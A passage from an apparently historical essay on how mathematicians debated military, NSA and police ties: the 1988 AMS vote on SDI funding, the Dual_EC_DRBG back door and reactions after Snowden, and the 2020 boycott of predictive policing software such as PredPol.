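| Motion | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. No AMS support for SDI | 4,034 (57%) | 2,293 (33%) | 719 (10%) |
| II. A larger non-military share of funding | 5,193 (74%) | 1,317 (19%) | 539 (8%) |
| III. More support for individual researchers | 6,278 (89%) | 298 (4%) | 469 (7%) |
| IV. A balanced share for basic research | 6,355 (90%) | 304 (4%) | 385 (5%) |
| V. Open calls and expert review | 6,192 (88%) | 257 (4%) | 590 (8%) |

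The tellers counted 7,075 ballots, seven of them invalid. Shulman's *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds* gives the membership as 20,000, so turnout was about 35 per cent. That was high for the AMS, with nearly twice the usual number of voters in its elections, but only about a fifth of all members voted for the motion against SDI.

The press made the result sound more radical than it was. Members had asked for a smaller military share of their discipline's funding, and any member could still take a Pentagon grant, or even SDI money. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reported that they had voted to oppose military funding of their discipline. It also gave the margin on the second motion as two to one, when the count was nearly four to one.

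The second motion won 1,159 more votes than the first. It was based on the harm that narrow programmes and weak peer review might do to mathematics, so a mathematician who had no objection to the Pentagon could still support it. The first motion required a judgement about a weapon. Yet the society's president, G. D. Mostow, explained the first motion's result by members' doubts that SDI would work and their worries about its cost. He did not describe it as a moral objection to war work.

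### What the vote changed

In 1991 Thurston, Davis and another council member, Steven Weintraub, asked what the officers had done about the referendum. The first motion had been easy to obey. William Browder, who had recently been president of the American Mathematical Society, told its council that "the inaction called for has been carried out". The executive director, William Jaco, reported that nobody representing the society had sought SDI money or helped others to get it.

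The second motion was much harder to carry out, because the AMS controlled neither budget. Officers lobbied for the NSF and joined a coalition that did the same. In 1990 the society joined other scientific bodies in a campaign to spend the savings from the end of the Cold War on research, but the crisis in the Persian Gulf stopped it within two months. A budget agreement in Congress that autumn prevented any transfer of defence savings to civilian programmes for several years.

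Browder also noticed that the motion's two aims could conflict. Suppose mathematics receives $60 million from civilian agencies and $40 million from the military. If the Pentagon adds $20 million for basic research, total funding rises, which was one of the motion's aims, but the civilian share falls from 60 to 50 per cent. An officer of the society who wanted to follow the motion would not know whether to welcome the money.

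After the vote, Browder reported a "noticeable coldness" from many of the officials who ran the military's mathematics programmes. They had spent years persuading their superiors that mathematics was worth funding, and some felt that the AMS had rejected their work. A substantial number of members resigned in protest, most of them also members of SIAM, the applied mathematicians' society. Senior people at the NSF were puzzled that mathematicians seemed to want it to carry the burden of funding mathematics alone.

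Neither Browder nor Jaco reported what had happened to the civilian share. In January 2000 the *Notices* ran an article by Allyn Jackson, "Declining Mathematics Funding at the DoD". *The NSA and the Social Responsibility of Mathematicians* (Korman and Tong, 2016) lists it in its references. The end of the Cold War is a likelier cause of that decline than the mathematicians' vote. A cut in military grants also raises the civilian share without increasing any mathematician's funding, so it would have met only half of what members had voted for.

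### Should a learned society stay neutral?

Members of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences argued for neutrality in an October 1969 statement in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard University* (1969). They conceded that a centre of learning cannot be wholly neutral, but thought it must try to be. They argued that if a university took part in politics as an institution, society would not long leave it free to pursue learning. They did not object to professors taking political action as individuals or in groups.

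A learned society differs slightly because it does not employ its members and they can leave. But leaving is harder when the society runs the journals and conferences that a career depends on. The 2,293 members who voted against the first motion still belonged to a society that had taken a position against SDI. They could most reasonably complain that the 4,034 who voted for it could have published a letter under their own names, as opponents of the Vietnam War had done. But a letter would not have stopped the society's officers from seeking SDI money on everyone's behalf.

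Neutralists also argue that mathematicians have no special knowledge of defence policy. This is half right about SDI. The system would have depended on enormous computer programs that nobody could test in a real attack, and many mathematicians have expertise close to the question of whether such software could be reliable. The AMS held a panel on that question at its January 1987 meeting. But whether a missile shield would make nuclear war more likely depends on how governments would react to it, and expertise in a field like topology doesn't help predict that. The first motion made claims about both questions in one sentence and attributed them to "many scientists".

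The objection based on tax status is weaker. American law bars tax-exempt educational organizations from supporting candidates for office and limits how much they can lobby for legislation, but it allows them to take positions on public policy. A motion about which funders the society would ask for grants was well within those limits.

Many members probably worried more about money. Dawson's *Math Society Copes With Change at 100*, published while members were voting, reported that federal support for pure mathematics had not kept up with inflation. Donald Hicks, a Pentagon official, had said that academic critics were free to make statements and "I'm free not to give money". During the count at the 1987 business meeting, a leading mathematician muttered that his colleagues were shooting themselves in the foot. Fear of losing grants is a reason to keep quiet, but a society that keeps quiet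 for that reason is hardly neutral, because its funders have influenced its position.

The main reply is that a society already takes a position when it accepts money and advertisements. The AMS council accepted the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, as a corporate member at the same meeting where it sent back the compromise on SDI. Officers had asked beforehand whether it was appropriate to admit a body from which the society sought grants. Lamperti thought that talk of "knowledge for its own sake" kept scientists from seeing the part they played.

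The reply is stronger for some dealings than for others. The AMS could reasonably call it neutral to print both the recruiters' advertisements and the appeal against war work in the *Notices*. Lobbying for SDI grants would have actively helped the programme. By forbidding such lobbying, the first motion made the society's conduct more neutral, even though the motion's preamble condemned the programme. The rejected compromise would have done nearly the same without requiring members to agree about nuclear strategy.

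Objections to military ties can also go too far. According to the American Mathematical Society's *January 1988 Council Minutes* (1988), Weintraub objected to the society's use of Arpanet, a military computer network, but withdrew the objection on learning that the society was using the Internet, a civilian offshoot. Almost every research tool has some military origins, so origins alone cannot make its users complicit. It matters more whether using the tool now helps the military or lends it approval.

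The American Mathematical Society had never been neutral about the treatment of mathematicians. Its *August 1979 Council Minutes* (1979) record a threat to stop translating a leading Soviet journal unless the Soviet Academy of Sciences satisfactorily answered the council's inquiry. In 1987 the council affirmed every mathematician's right to attend international congresses. It was more hesitant in August 1991, when its human rights committee asked it to call on Israel to reopen two universities in the West Bank. The council agreed to consider the resolution, then voted to postpone it, although closing a university affects the mathematicians who work there.

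### Moving a congress

The AMS had taken two years to get from the first draft of its motions to a vote. The IMU acted far more quickly when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It had planned to hold that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians in St Petersburg, but on 26 February its executive committee moved the whole congress online. It later held the prize ceremony and the meeting of national delegates in Helsinki.

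Like the AMS members who left Chicago in 1969, the IMU was deciding only where to meet. It did not have to judge anyone's research or give up a source of grants. The invasion was so flagrant that few IMU member countries would have defended the venue, and mathematicians had learned during two years of the pandemic how to hold a conference online. Before the war, when the case for moving was less clear, the IMU had kept the congress in St Petersburg despite campaigners' calls for a boycott over the imprisonment of Azat Miftakhov, a Moscow mathematics student.

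The 2026 congress, in Philadelphia, raised a different problem. From June 2025 the United States barred entry to most citizens of twelve countries, including Iran, and it later extended the list. In 1987 the AMS had stated that no mathematician should be kept from a congress by "the government of the host country". Lorch had spoken for that statement when the usual offenders were governments that refused to let their own scientists leave, but in 2026 the host government was the AMS's own. Moving the congress would have spared some mathematicians a visa refusal, but it would also have penalised American organisers who had no say in the policy. The IMU kept the congress in Philadelphia.

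## What did mathematicians do after the NSA's mass surveillance was revealed?

In 1987, the NSA became a corporate member of the AMS and started a programme of grants for mathematicians. The connection caused little argument until June 2013, when newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had copied. The documents showed that the NSA and its British partner, GCHQ, were collecting phone and internet records on whole populations. They also contained evidence that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption the public relied on. Some mathematicians then wanted the AMS and the London Mathematical Society (LMS) to stop cooperating with the agencies.

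### How the agencies were tied to mathematics

People often call the NSA the largest employer of mathematicians in the world, but outsiders cannot check this because the agency does not publish how many it employs. In *Breach of Trust*, a *Science* article, Bohannon (2015) puts the agency's total staff in the tens of thousands.

Grants were the most visible tie between mathematicians and the NSA. In 2014 the agency received 304 proposals for unclassified research in algebra, number theory, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics. It funded 45 of them, along with 9 of 22 proposed conferences, according to the NSA's *Grants for Research in the Mathematical Sciences* (2014). Before the agency made its choices, a panel appointed by the AMS ranked the proposals, as AMS panels had done since the early 1990s. The agency did not consider proposals on cryptology or support anyone who had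 another federal grant for the same period. The programme's budget for 2015 was $4 million, while other federal agencies gave mathematicians more than $400 million a year.

Mathematics professors could also spend a year or more at the NSA working on secret problems, and the agency paid half their salary in term time and all of it in summer. Undergraduates could apply for a summer programme to work on real codebreaking problems. The agency's head of human resources told Congress in 2002 that it had a better chance of employing students if it met them early. Bohannon reports that by 2015 it had a full-time representative at each of 55 universities and had given some universities between $2.5 million and $4.5 million for a single research group on computer security. It also recruited at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, the main annual event in American mathematics. Benton's *Mathematicians Urge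 Colleagues To Refuse To Work For The NSA* notes that the January 2014 meetings were in Baltimore, 22 minutes from the agency's headquarters.

In Britain, GCHQ worked with the University of Bristol in a research centre called the Heilbronn Institute. The institute had recently agreed to give the LMS up to £20,000 a year, about 0.7 per cent of the society's income, towards courses for young mathematicians.

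### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

The documents implicated mathematics most directly through Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. When someone logs in to a bank's website, both computers need secret numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. The computers usually produce these numbers by starting from a random value and repeating a fixed calculation. At each step the generator holds a number called its state, which it uses to calculate an output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output, so the state has to stay secret even if the outputs become public.

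Dual_EC_DRBG calculates with points on an elliptic curve. An example of such a curve is the set of whole-number solutions of y² = x³ + 2x + 2, where only remainders on division by a fixed prime count. A fixed rule adds any two points on the curve to give a third, and sP means s copies of the point P added together. Let x(A) stand for the first coordinate of a point A. The standard supplies two points, P and Q, and a generator in state s makes three calculations:

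r = x(sP)

output = x(rQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(rP)

On the curves in the standard, P is always some multiple of Q, say P = dQ. A spy who knows d can work out the point rQ from the output and multiply it by d. The result is d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP, whose first coordinate is the next state. The number d is therefore a back door, a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows about it get past the protection.

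To follow the attack with small numbers, take the curve above with remainders on division by 17, and let Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the state is 2, then 2P = (16, 13), so r = 16. The point 16Q is (10, 11), so the generator outputs 10. A spy who sees the 10 finds two points on the curve with that first coordinate, (10, 6) and (10, 11). Multiplying them by 3 gives (7, 6) and (7, 11). Either way the next state is 7, and the spy can calculate the next output, 16.

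The real generator uses primes of at least 78 digits. It drops 16 bits from each output, so the spy has 65,536 possible values to try, which a computer can do quickly, and can use the next output to check which one is right. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, the Microsoft cryptographers who pointed out the weakness in 2007, found in experiments that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. The generator produces 30 bytes per step on the smallest curve.

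Cryptographers believe that calculating d from P and Q alone is infeasible without a quantum computer. But whoever chose the points could have picked d first and used it to calculate one point from the other. Thomas Hales, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, explained this to the AMS's members in *The NSA Back Door to NIST* (2014), published in the *Notices*. He compared spotting the weakness to solving an undergraduate homework problem, and found it unsettling that the experts responsible for the standard had apparently not asked about it.

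### Where the generator came from

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical standards for the American government, and companies around the world tend to adopt them too. NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. Users could have chosen their own P and Q, but anyone who wanted government certification had to use the published ones, and NIST did not explain how those had been chosen. It kept the generator in the standard for years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

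In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and become the standard's sole editor. Reuters later reported a secret $10 million contract between the NSA and RSA, a security company that distributed the generator. NIST withdrew its support in April 2014. According to a review it published that July, NIST had deferred to the NSA because the agency knew far more about elliptic curves. The mathematics had been public since 2007, so it was probably the leak that forced NIST to act.

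Conclusive proof would require showing that the NSA knows d, which nobody outside the agency has done, but the circumstantial case is very strong. Ronald Rivest, who co-invented RSA encryption and advised the NIST review, thought the standard "almost certainly" contained a back door (quoted in Woit 2014, *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*). If the NSA had chosen the points innocently, it could have explained how, but it refused to tell NIST. Hales concluded that a design with such a clear mathematical structure was "no accident".

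Critics disagreed about who could use the back door. Rivest thought the design leaked users' keys to the NSA and to no one else. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, wrote that anyone skilled and malicious enough could exploit it. Rivest was right about the published points, since an outsider would need d. But in December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that someone had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of the generator with a different point, which would let whoever chose it read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

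### The call to sever ties

In a letter in the December 2013 *Notices*, Alexander Beilinson, a University of Chicago mathematician who had spent half his life in the Soviet Union, called on the AMS to cut all ties with the NSA. He wanted working for the agency to become "socially unacceptable", as working for the KGB had been for many people in his youth.

Beilinson's comparison distracted readers from his proposal. *Severing Ties with the NSA* (Leinster, 2013), a post on a mathematics blog, drew attention to the letter. The mathematician Mike Shulman replied that all governments spy and that the NSA's mathematicians deserved more respect because they helped to protect free societies. Leinster answered that watching particular suspects was different from recording everyone. Another reader pointed out that the KGB took its orders from the Communist Party, and thought that a boycott of the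 NSA would let the politicians who directed it escape blame.

For more than four years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Keith Devlin of Stanford University worked on an unclassified project, funded by the Defense Department, to help intelligence analysts extract information from huge collections of data. In his essay in Harris (2014), *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations*, published in the *Notices*, he wrote that the intelligence services had betrayed those who helped them. He said he would not work with them again and urged other mathematicians to refuse too.

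Devlin also argued that mass surveillance could not work, because expanding it adds far more innocent people than terrorists. If 3,000 people in a population of 300 million were planning attacks, a computer test that classified 99 per cent of people correctly would flag 2,970 of the plotters and about 3 million innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged would be a plotter. This is a strong argument against searching a whole population for suspicious patterns, but a weaker one against storing everyone's records so that analysts can look up the contacts of someone they already suspect.

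Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota, who had worked on cryptography for over thirty years, wrote the other essay. He accepted nearly all of the critics' facts, called the weakening of security standards inexcusable, and thought the fear of terrorism had reached an absurd level. But he opposed severing ties with the NSA and did not discourage his students from applying there. He argued that the country needed an agency to spy on hostile actors and protect its own networks. He also expected that the NSA's collection would soon be tiny compared with the data held elsewhere, most of it in databases less well protected than the agency's.

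Stefan Forcey of the University of Akron faced a more awkward choice because an NSA grant supported his research. He published a criticism of the agency in the *Notices* in January 2014 but kept the grant, after trusted advisers told him that public money for open research was worth having. When he finished a paper under the grant in 2015, he put a pointed comment about the NSA in the acknowledgements, where authors normally thank their funders.

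### Leinster's proposals in Britain

Leinster asked the LMS in November 2013 what connections it had with GCHQ. In December, someone who had attended a meeting of the society's council told him informally that its members unanimously agreed the LMS should be open about the relationship. It took Leinster nearly three months in all, and some persistence, to get the answer from the society's president, Terry Lyons, who told him about the money from the Heilbronn Institute and added that GCHQ had no say in what the courses covered.

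The LMS then invited Leinster to write the first article for a new opinion section of its newsletter. In the article, which he reprinted in *Should Mathematicians Cooperate with GCHQ?* (2014), he wrote that individual mathematicians could stop working for GCHQ, heads of department could refuse to give staff leave to work there, and the LMS could turn down the money. He thought mathematicians should at least talk about it.

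His second proposal, that heads of department refuse staff leave to work at GCHQ, is the hardest to defend, because it makes the choice for a colleague who may think the work honourable, while a mathematician who stays away decides only for themselves. Turning down the LMS's grant would have been easier, since the society could have managed without 0.7 per cent of its income.

Leinster rejected a common comparison between mathematicians and the physicists who built the atomic bomb. He wrote that the physicists knew what they were making, whereas a mathematician at GCHQ may have little idea how the agency will use a result. Not knowing partly excuses people who helped before the 2013 leak, but it is a much weaker excuse for anyone who kept helping afterward.

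### The NSA's defence

The *Notices* had trouble finding anyone to defend the agency. Harris and Jackson suspected that legal restrictions kept some of those who declined from speaking publicly. Later in 2014 they found a defender, Richard George, who had worked as a mathematician at the NSA for 41 years. He wrote that his colleagues would not dream of violating citizens' rights, and that he had never heard of a proven weakness in an algorithm "that's linked to NSA; just innuendo".

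Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, followed with a longer article in the *Notices* for February 2015. He said the agency should have stopped supporting Dual_EC_DRBG as soon as researchers discovered it could contain a trapdoor, and he called the failure to do so "regrettable". He denied that the agency had a wider plan to undermine internet encryption. But he did not say how the NSA had chosen P and Q, or deny that it had built in a back door.

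Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, thought the omission made the article misleading. Woit (2015), *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, argued that the AMS should have made Wertheimer either answer the question or say that he was not allowed to. A reader replied that Wertheimer had been clear enough, since he regretted only that the NSA kept backing the generator after the public knew of the danger. The wording allows that reading, but it also allows one more flattering to the NSA, that the agency itself learned of the danger only in 2007, and an editor could have asked Wertheimer which he meant.

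Leonid Reyzin, a computer scientist at Boston University, organised a reply, which the *Notices* printed in its June/July issue. It had 30 signatories (Reyzin 2015), including Hales, Leinster, Woit and several cryptographers, among them Phillip Rogaway, who was pressing his field to face the same question. They accused Wertheimer of leaving out the most important evidence. The NSA had called the task of getting the standard accepted a "challenge in finesse", paid a leading company to make the generator its default, and suppressed discussion of where the points came from. They added that the design made mathematical sense only as a back door.

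Both sides also appealed to the agency's history with the Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted in the 1970s. The NSA had secretly strengthened part of the design against an attack not yet publicly known, and its defenders cited this as a case where suspicion had proved unfair. But according to the agency's declassified history, it also tried to persuade IBM, the designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The two settled on 56 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of keys a codebreaker has to try, so losing eight bits made an exhaustive search 256 times faster. The NSA had strengthened the cipher against other attackers while keeping it weak enough for an organisation with very large computers to break. Dual_EC_DRBG, which only the holder of d can exploit, would have served the same two aims.

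### What the societies decided

The AMS took no action, although its president, David Vogan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among those who wanted it to. He compared deliberately breaking commercial encryption to falsifying medical research for profit, because both damage the standing of science. In 2014 he raised the matter with one of the society's governing committees, at a meeting he described to Bohannon as "terrible". The other leaders showed little interest in making a public statement about the NSA's ethics, and even less in cutting ties with the agency. Vogan thought that most ordinary members felt the same way. His term ended early in 2015.

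This account comes from someone who lost the argument, and the committee did not publish its own. In a letter to the *Notices*, reprinted in *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA* (2015), Leinster asked the society for its reasons. He also asked whether the leadership was certain that members supported the partnership, and what the NSA would have to do before the AMS ended it. He argued that continuing to cooperate was as political as stopping. In a June 2015 comment on *More on the AMS and NSA*, he wrote that he had still seen no public justification from the AMS and no statement from the LMS, though he said the *Notices* had an excellent record of printing the debate.

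Even a break with the NSA would have been fairly modest. Woit suggested that the AMS stop choosing the panels that reviewed grant proposals and let the NSA choose them itself, as other government funders did. Mathematicians could still have applied for the grants, but the society would no longer have lent its name to the programme.

### Why so little happened

The sums were small, which makes money a weaker explanation than it first appears. The NSA's programme was worth less than 1 per cent of what mathematicians received from other federal agencies. In 1988, when AMS members had far more military money to lose, they voted by clear majorities to keep the society out of the "Star Wars" missile programme and to seek a larger civilian share of funding. The NSA's grants did matter a great deal to the people who held them, who had no other federal support because the agency excluded anyone with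 another federal grant for the same period. Universities with large NSA contracts also had more at stake than the AMS did.

Jobs probably tied mathematicians to the NSA more strongly than grants did. One anonymous commenter on Leinster's blog wrote that many mathematicians went to the NSA because no university would hire them, and would go on working for "whoever can pay their bills". Shulman replied that others preferred working there to academic life. A professor who supported Beilinson's boycott would have been telling students to avoid one of the largest employers in their subject.

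Patriotism led some mathematicians to stay loyal to the NSA and others to criticise it. One mathematician, who spoke to Bohannon anonymously, had taken several breaks from university research to work for the agency because he felt morally obliged to help prevent another 11 September. The revelations unsettled him because people who had joined for that reason cared a great deal about the ethics of the agency's mission. Devlin had similar motives and ended up refusing. Patriotism explains why many mathematicians would not shun the agency, but not why the AMS would not even criticise it.

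Many people thought that surveillance was a matter for elected politicians. Ciaran McCreesh, a computer scientist who commented on Leinster's newsletter article, pointed out that American voters had repeatedly re-elected the people who passed the surveillance laws, and asked whether a small, publicly funded group should obstruct what the public wanted. Another reader replied that withholding one's own labour obstructs nobody. Leinster doubted that the public had known enough to consent. In June 2015, Congress dealt with part of the problem by voting to end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But the law did not address the weakening of encryption standards, the part that mathematicians understood best and most voters had never heard of.

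The most direct evidence is for indifference. Korman and Tong counted 33 people from mathematics departments who signed an academic declaration against mass surveillance between January 2014 and February 2015. In one month of early 2015, more than 2,000 people signed a petition to save the funding of a mathematics institute in Minnesota. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because mathematicians had many other ways to oppose surveillance and many of them used the institute. Still, the opponents of Star Wars had found more than 400 co-sponsors for their motions, and that support eventually led to a ballot of all AMS members. The NSA's critics wrote forceful letters but did not build a comparable campaign inside the AMS.

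Hales told Bohannon that everyone knew colleagues who had worked for the agency and came back with apparent "amnesia" about what they had done, and that almost nobody had cared. Secrecy makes it easier not to care. Mathematicians in 2013 had to judge colleagues who could not say whether they had worked on surveillance, on protecting government communications or on something else, whereas people who disapproved of Star Wars could judge a weapon that the president had described on television.

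### What became of the grants

The NSA itself ended most of the arrangement that Beilinson had attacked. In 2016 it announced that it could not fund any new proposals in the coming financial year and thanked the AMS for its support (Leinster, 2016, *NSA Axes Math Grants*). John Baez, a mathematical physicist who had signed Reyzin's letter, wondered whether the agency had tired of the bad publicity. The NSA gave budgetary reasons, and no public evidence contradicts them. GCHQ, by contrast, was expanding its grants to mathematicians.

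In 2024, the NSA said on its *Mathematical Sciences Program* page that it was still unable to offer new research grants "for continuing budgetary reasons". It continued to pay for sabbaticals and undergraduate research, and it offered up to $25,000 for a conference. The AMS's reviewing panel had therefore lost the research proposals that had made up most of its work, though the society had never decided to stop reviewing them.

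The AMS kept other ties to security work. In January 2025 it held a special session on data science for national security at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Seattle, which set out to highlight the role of mathematics in government, according to the meetings' *AMS Special Session on Mathematical Frontiers of Data Science for National Security* (2025). Later that year American mathematicians had a more urgent worry, the loss of federal funding. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* reported a 72 per cent reduction in federal funding for mathematics. The AMS offered $1 million in emergency grants, a quarter of what the NSA had budgeted for its programme ten years earlier.

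## Why did mathematicians call for a boycott of police work in 2020, and what came of it?

Mathematicians outside the NSA could only guess at what its staff did, but the next large dispute, in June 2020, concerned software whose makers had published its central formula in a statistics journal. That May, a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism had spread across the United States. In *Boycott collaboration with police*, a one-page letter to the *Notices*, Aougab, Ardila and colleagues (2020) called on mathematicians to stop working with police departments.

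The ten people who wrote the letter criticised one company in particular, PredPol, which sold forecasts of where crime would happen. More than fifty police departments used its algorithms in 2019, according to *Let’s Take Responsibility For Our Math* (2020), a post on the AMS's blog for graduate students. They believed that such software kept sending police back to neighbourhoods that were already over-policed. They also wrote that it was "simply too easy to create a 'scientific' veneer for racism", as quoted in Salon's *Mathematicians urge peers to stop working on racist “predictive policing” technology* (2020).

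### How PredPol made its forecasts

PredPol forecast places, not people. Its model came from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglaries follow a similar pattern, since a street that has just had one is more likely to have another soon. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided a police area into boxes 150 metres square and gave each box n an expected rate of crime at time t:

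λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier crimes recorded in the box. The background rate, μₙ, is high in a box that has had many crimes over the past year. Each crime sets off an average of θ further crimes, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the box's rate by 0.02 crimes a day at first and by half that a week later, adding 0.2 of a crime in all.

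The software estimated these numbers from the previous 365 days of records. Every morning it ranked the boxes and printed a map of the top 20 for officers to patrol. It used only the type, time and place of each crime, so the company could say its algorithm contained no data on race. But it had data only on crimes the police had recorded, and an area's share of recorded crime can differ from its share of all crime.

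### What the Los Angeles trial found

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a police crime analyst separately chose boxes, and a random draw decided whose map the officers got. The maps looked identical, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to spend any spare time in the boxes and use their own judgement there. The trial covered 510 days and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

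The algorithm predicted where crimes would occur more accurately than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, on days when officers did not have the algorithm's map, its boxes covered 1.3 per cent of the area and contained 4.7 per cent of the target crimes. The analyst's boxes, measured the same way, contained 2.1 per cent of the crimes.

The evidence that it reduced crime is much weaker. Mohler and colleagues compared each day's crime with the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime, which they converted into 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4 per cent. But the experiment randomly assigned only the maps, and officers patrolled the boxes when no calls were waiting. A day with a lot of crime may therefore have left them less time for patrol, which would produce the same pattern even if the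 patrols prevented nothing. A direct comparison of the two kinds of day shows hardly any difference. The Foothill division used each kind of map on 62 days and recorded 346 target crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's.

The paper disclosed that two of its authors had co-founded PredPol and three sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the participating police forces, in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, where the team had also tested the forecasts. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, the research organisation RAND ran a separate trial of a place-based model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime.

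Two of the same authors later checked whether the Los Angeles trial had changed who was arrested. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between the analyst's days and the algorithm's. In the Southwest division, officers arrested 1,887 Black people on the analyst's days and 1,818 on the algorithm's. Arrests inside the boxes in that division rose from 102 on the analyst's days to 208 on the algorithm's, but the algorithm's boxes also had about twice as much crime. Brantingham and colleagues also conceded that the trial was too imprecise to show that the algorithm had cut crime by more than the analysts had.

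The study of arrests addressed a narrower question than the protesters' question. If the Los Angeles police already arrested too many Black people, software that reproduced that pattern exactly would pass the study's test. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

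### Patrols that follow their own records

To find out whether police records are biased, researchers need a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) used census data and a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived in Oakland. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's records of drug crime and compared the areas it selected with that estimate. Lum's summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016), reports that the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although the survey data suggested that drug use was spread across much of the city.

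The simulation also showed that if officers found more crime where the algorithm sent them, the algorithm would send them there more often. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) used a simplified model of a city with two districts and one patrol to prove why this happens.

Suppose districts A and B have exactly the same amount of crime, but police records happen to start with two crimes in A and one in B. Each day the patrol picks a district at random, with odds in proportion to recorded crime, and adds one crime to the record wherever it goes. On the first day it has a 2/3 chance of going to A, which would make the record 3 to 1, and a 1/3 chance of going to B, which would make it 2 to 2. A's expected share of the record that evening is therefore

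2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

which is what it was in the morning. The same is true of every later day, so on average A never loses its head start. In the long run the patrols settle into a fixed split, but chance decides which. A's share ends up between 45 and 55 per cent only one time in ten, and above 90 per cent almost one time in five. If the records had started at 200 to 100, the split would nearly always settle close to two-thirds, and the police would go on treating A as twice as dangerous as B. More data doesn't help, because the patrol sees crime only in the district it visits.

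The result is worse if the patrol always goes to the district with the most recorded crime, which is closer to how a list of the top 20 boxes works. A then gets every patrol, and after 100 days the record is 102 to 1. Even when the patrol picks at random, a small real difference between the districts can have the same effect. Ensign and colleagues show that a patrol that finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B will eventually spend all its time in B.

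PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied to such criticism that the company used only crimes reported by victims, such as burglary, and never made forecasts for drug crime. This defence is better than the company's critics allowed, because residents can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the model of Ensign and colleagues, if reported and discovered crimes count equally in the 10 and 11 per cent example, B ends up with about 54 per cent of the patrols rather than its fair share of 52. The feedback loop disappears if only reported crimes count.

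But that result assumes that people everywhere report crime at the same rate, which the paper questions. Lum made the same point in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, adding that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because independent surveys of drug use existed. Unequal reporting can also understate crime in Black neighbourhoods, if residents distrust the police too much to call them. The Oakland simulation is strong evidence against forecasting drug crime from police records, but weaker evidence about the product PredPol said it was selling.

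A year after the letter, The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported on an investigation with another news site, Gizmodo, of more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to police. The Markup found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the targeted areas had three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average share of people on low incomes. Such a gap could come from biased records or from more burglary in poor areas, and we cannot determine which by comparing neighbourhoods.

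### The letter and the lecture

The campaign had its first result before the letter went out. In early June the AMS and the Association for Women in Mathematics (AWM) announced that Andrea Bertozzi would give their 2021 Noether Lecture. Bertozzi, an applied mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had co-authored the 2015 trial and invested in PredPol. Her lecture was not going to be about policing, but after protests on social media she suggested cancelling it, and the AWM announced the cancellation on 11 June. A *Nature* news report, reprinted by Portside as *Mathematicians Urge Colleagues to Boycott Police Work in Wake of Killings*, quotes the AWM's apology for its "insensitivity in the timing of the announcement".

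The apology angered some of the association's own student chapters. In their *Letter to AWM from student chapters*, they objected that the apology treated predictive policing as a problem of timing. They made seven demands, including that the AWM condemn research on predictive policing, join the boycott, and withhold the lecture's $500 prize and plaque. Their main evidence against Bertozzi was the Oakland simulation, and they did not mention that PredPol denied forecasting drug crime. Her investment gave them a better argument, because honouring someone who profits from a product can look like approval of the product.

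The boycott letter, dated 15 June, also called for a public audit of any algorithm with a potentially large effect on people. It urged mathematicians to work with community groups and oversight boards, and universities to teach the ethical and legal side of data science. It criticised the Institute for Computational and Experimental Research in Mathematics (ICERM), in Providence, Rhode Island, for sponsoring a workshop on predictive policing.

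More than 1,400 researchers had joined the call by the time of *Nature*'s report, compared with the 33 people from mathematics departments who had signed the academic declaration against mass surveillance. Signing was easy for most of them because few mathematicians had any police work to give up, whereas some professors in the 1980s had depended on Pentagon grants. The AMS said it had no official position on whether its members should advise the police.

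### The replies

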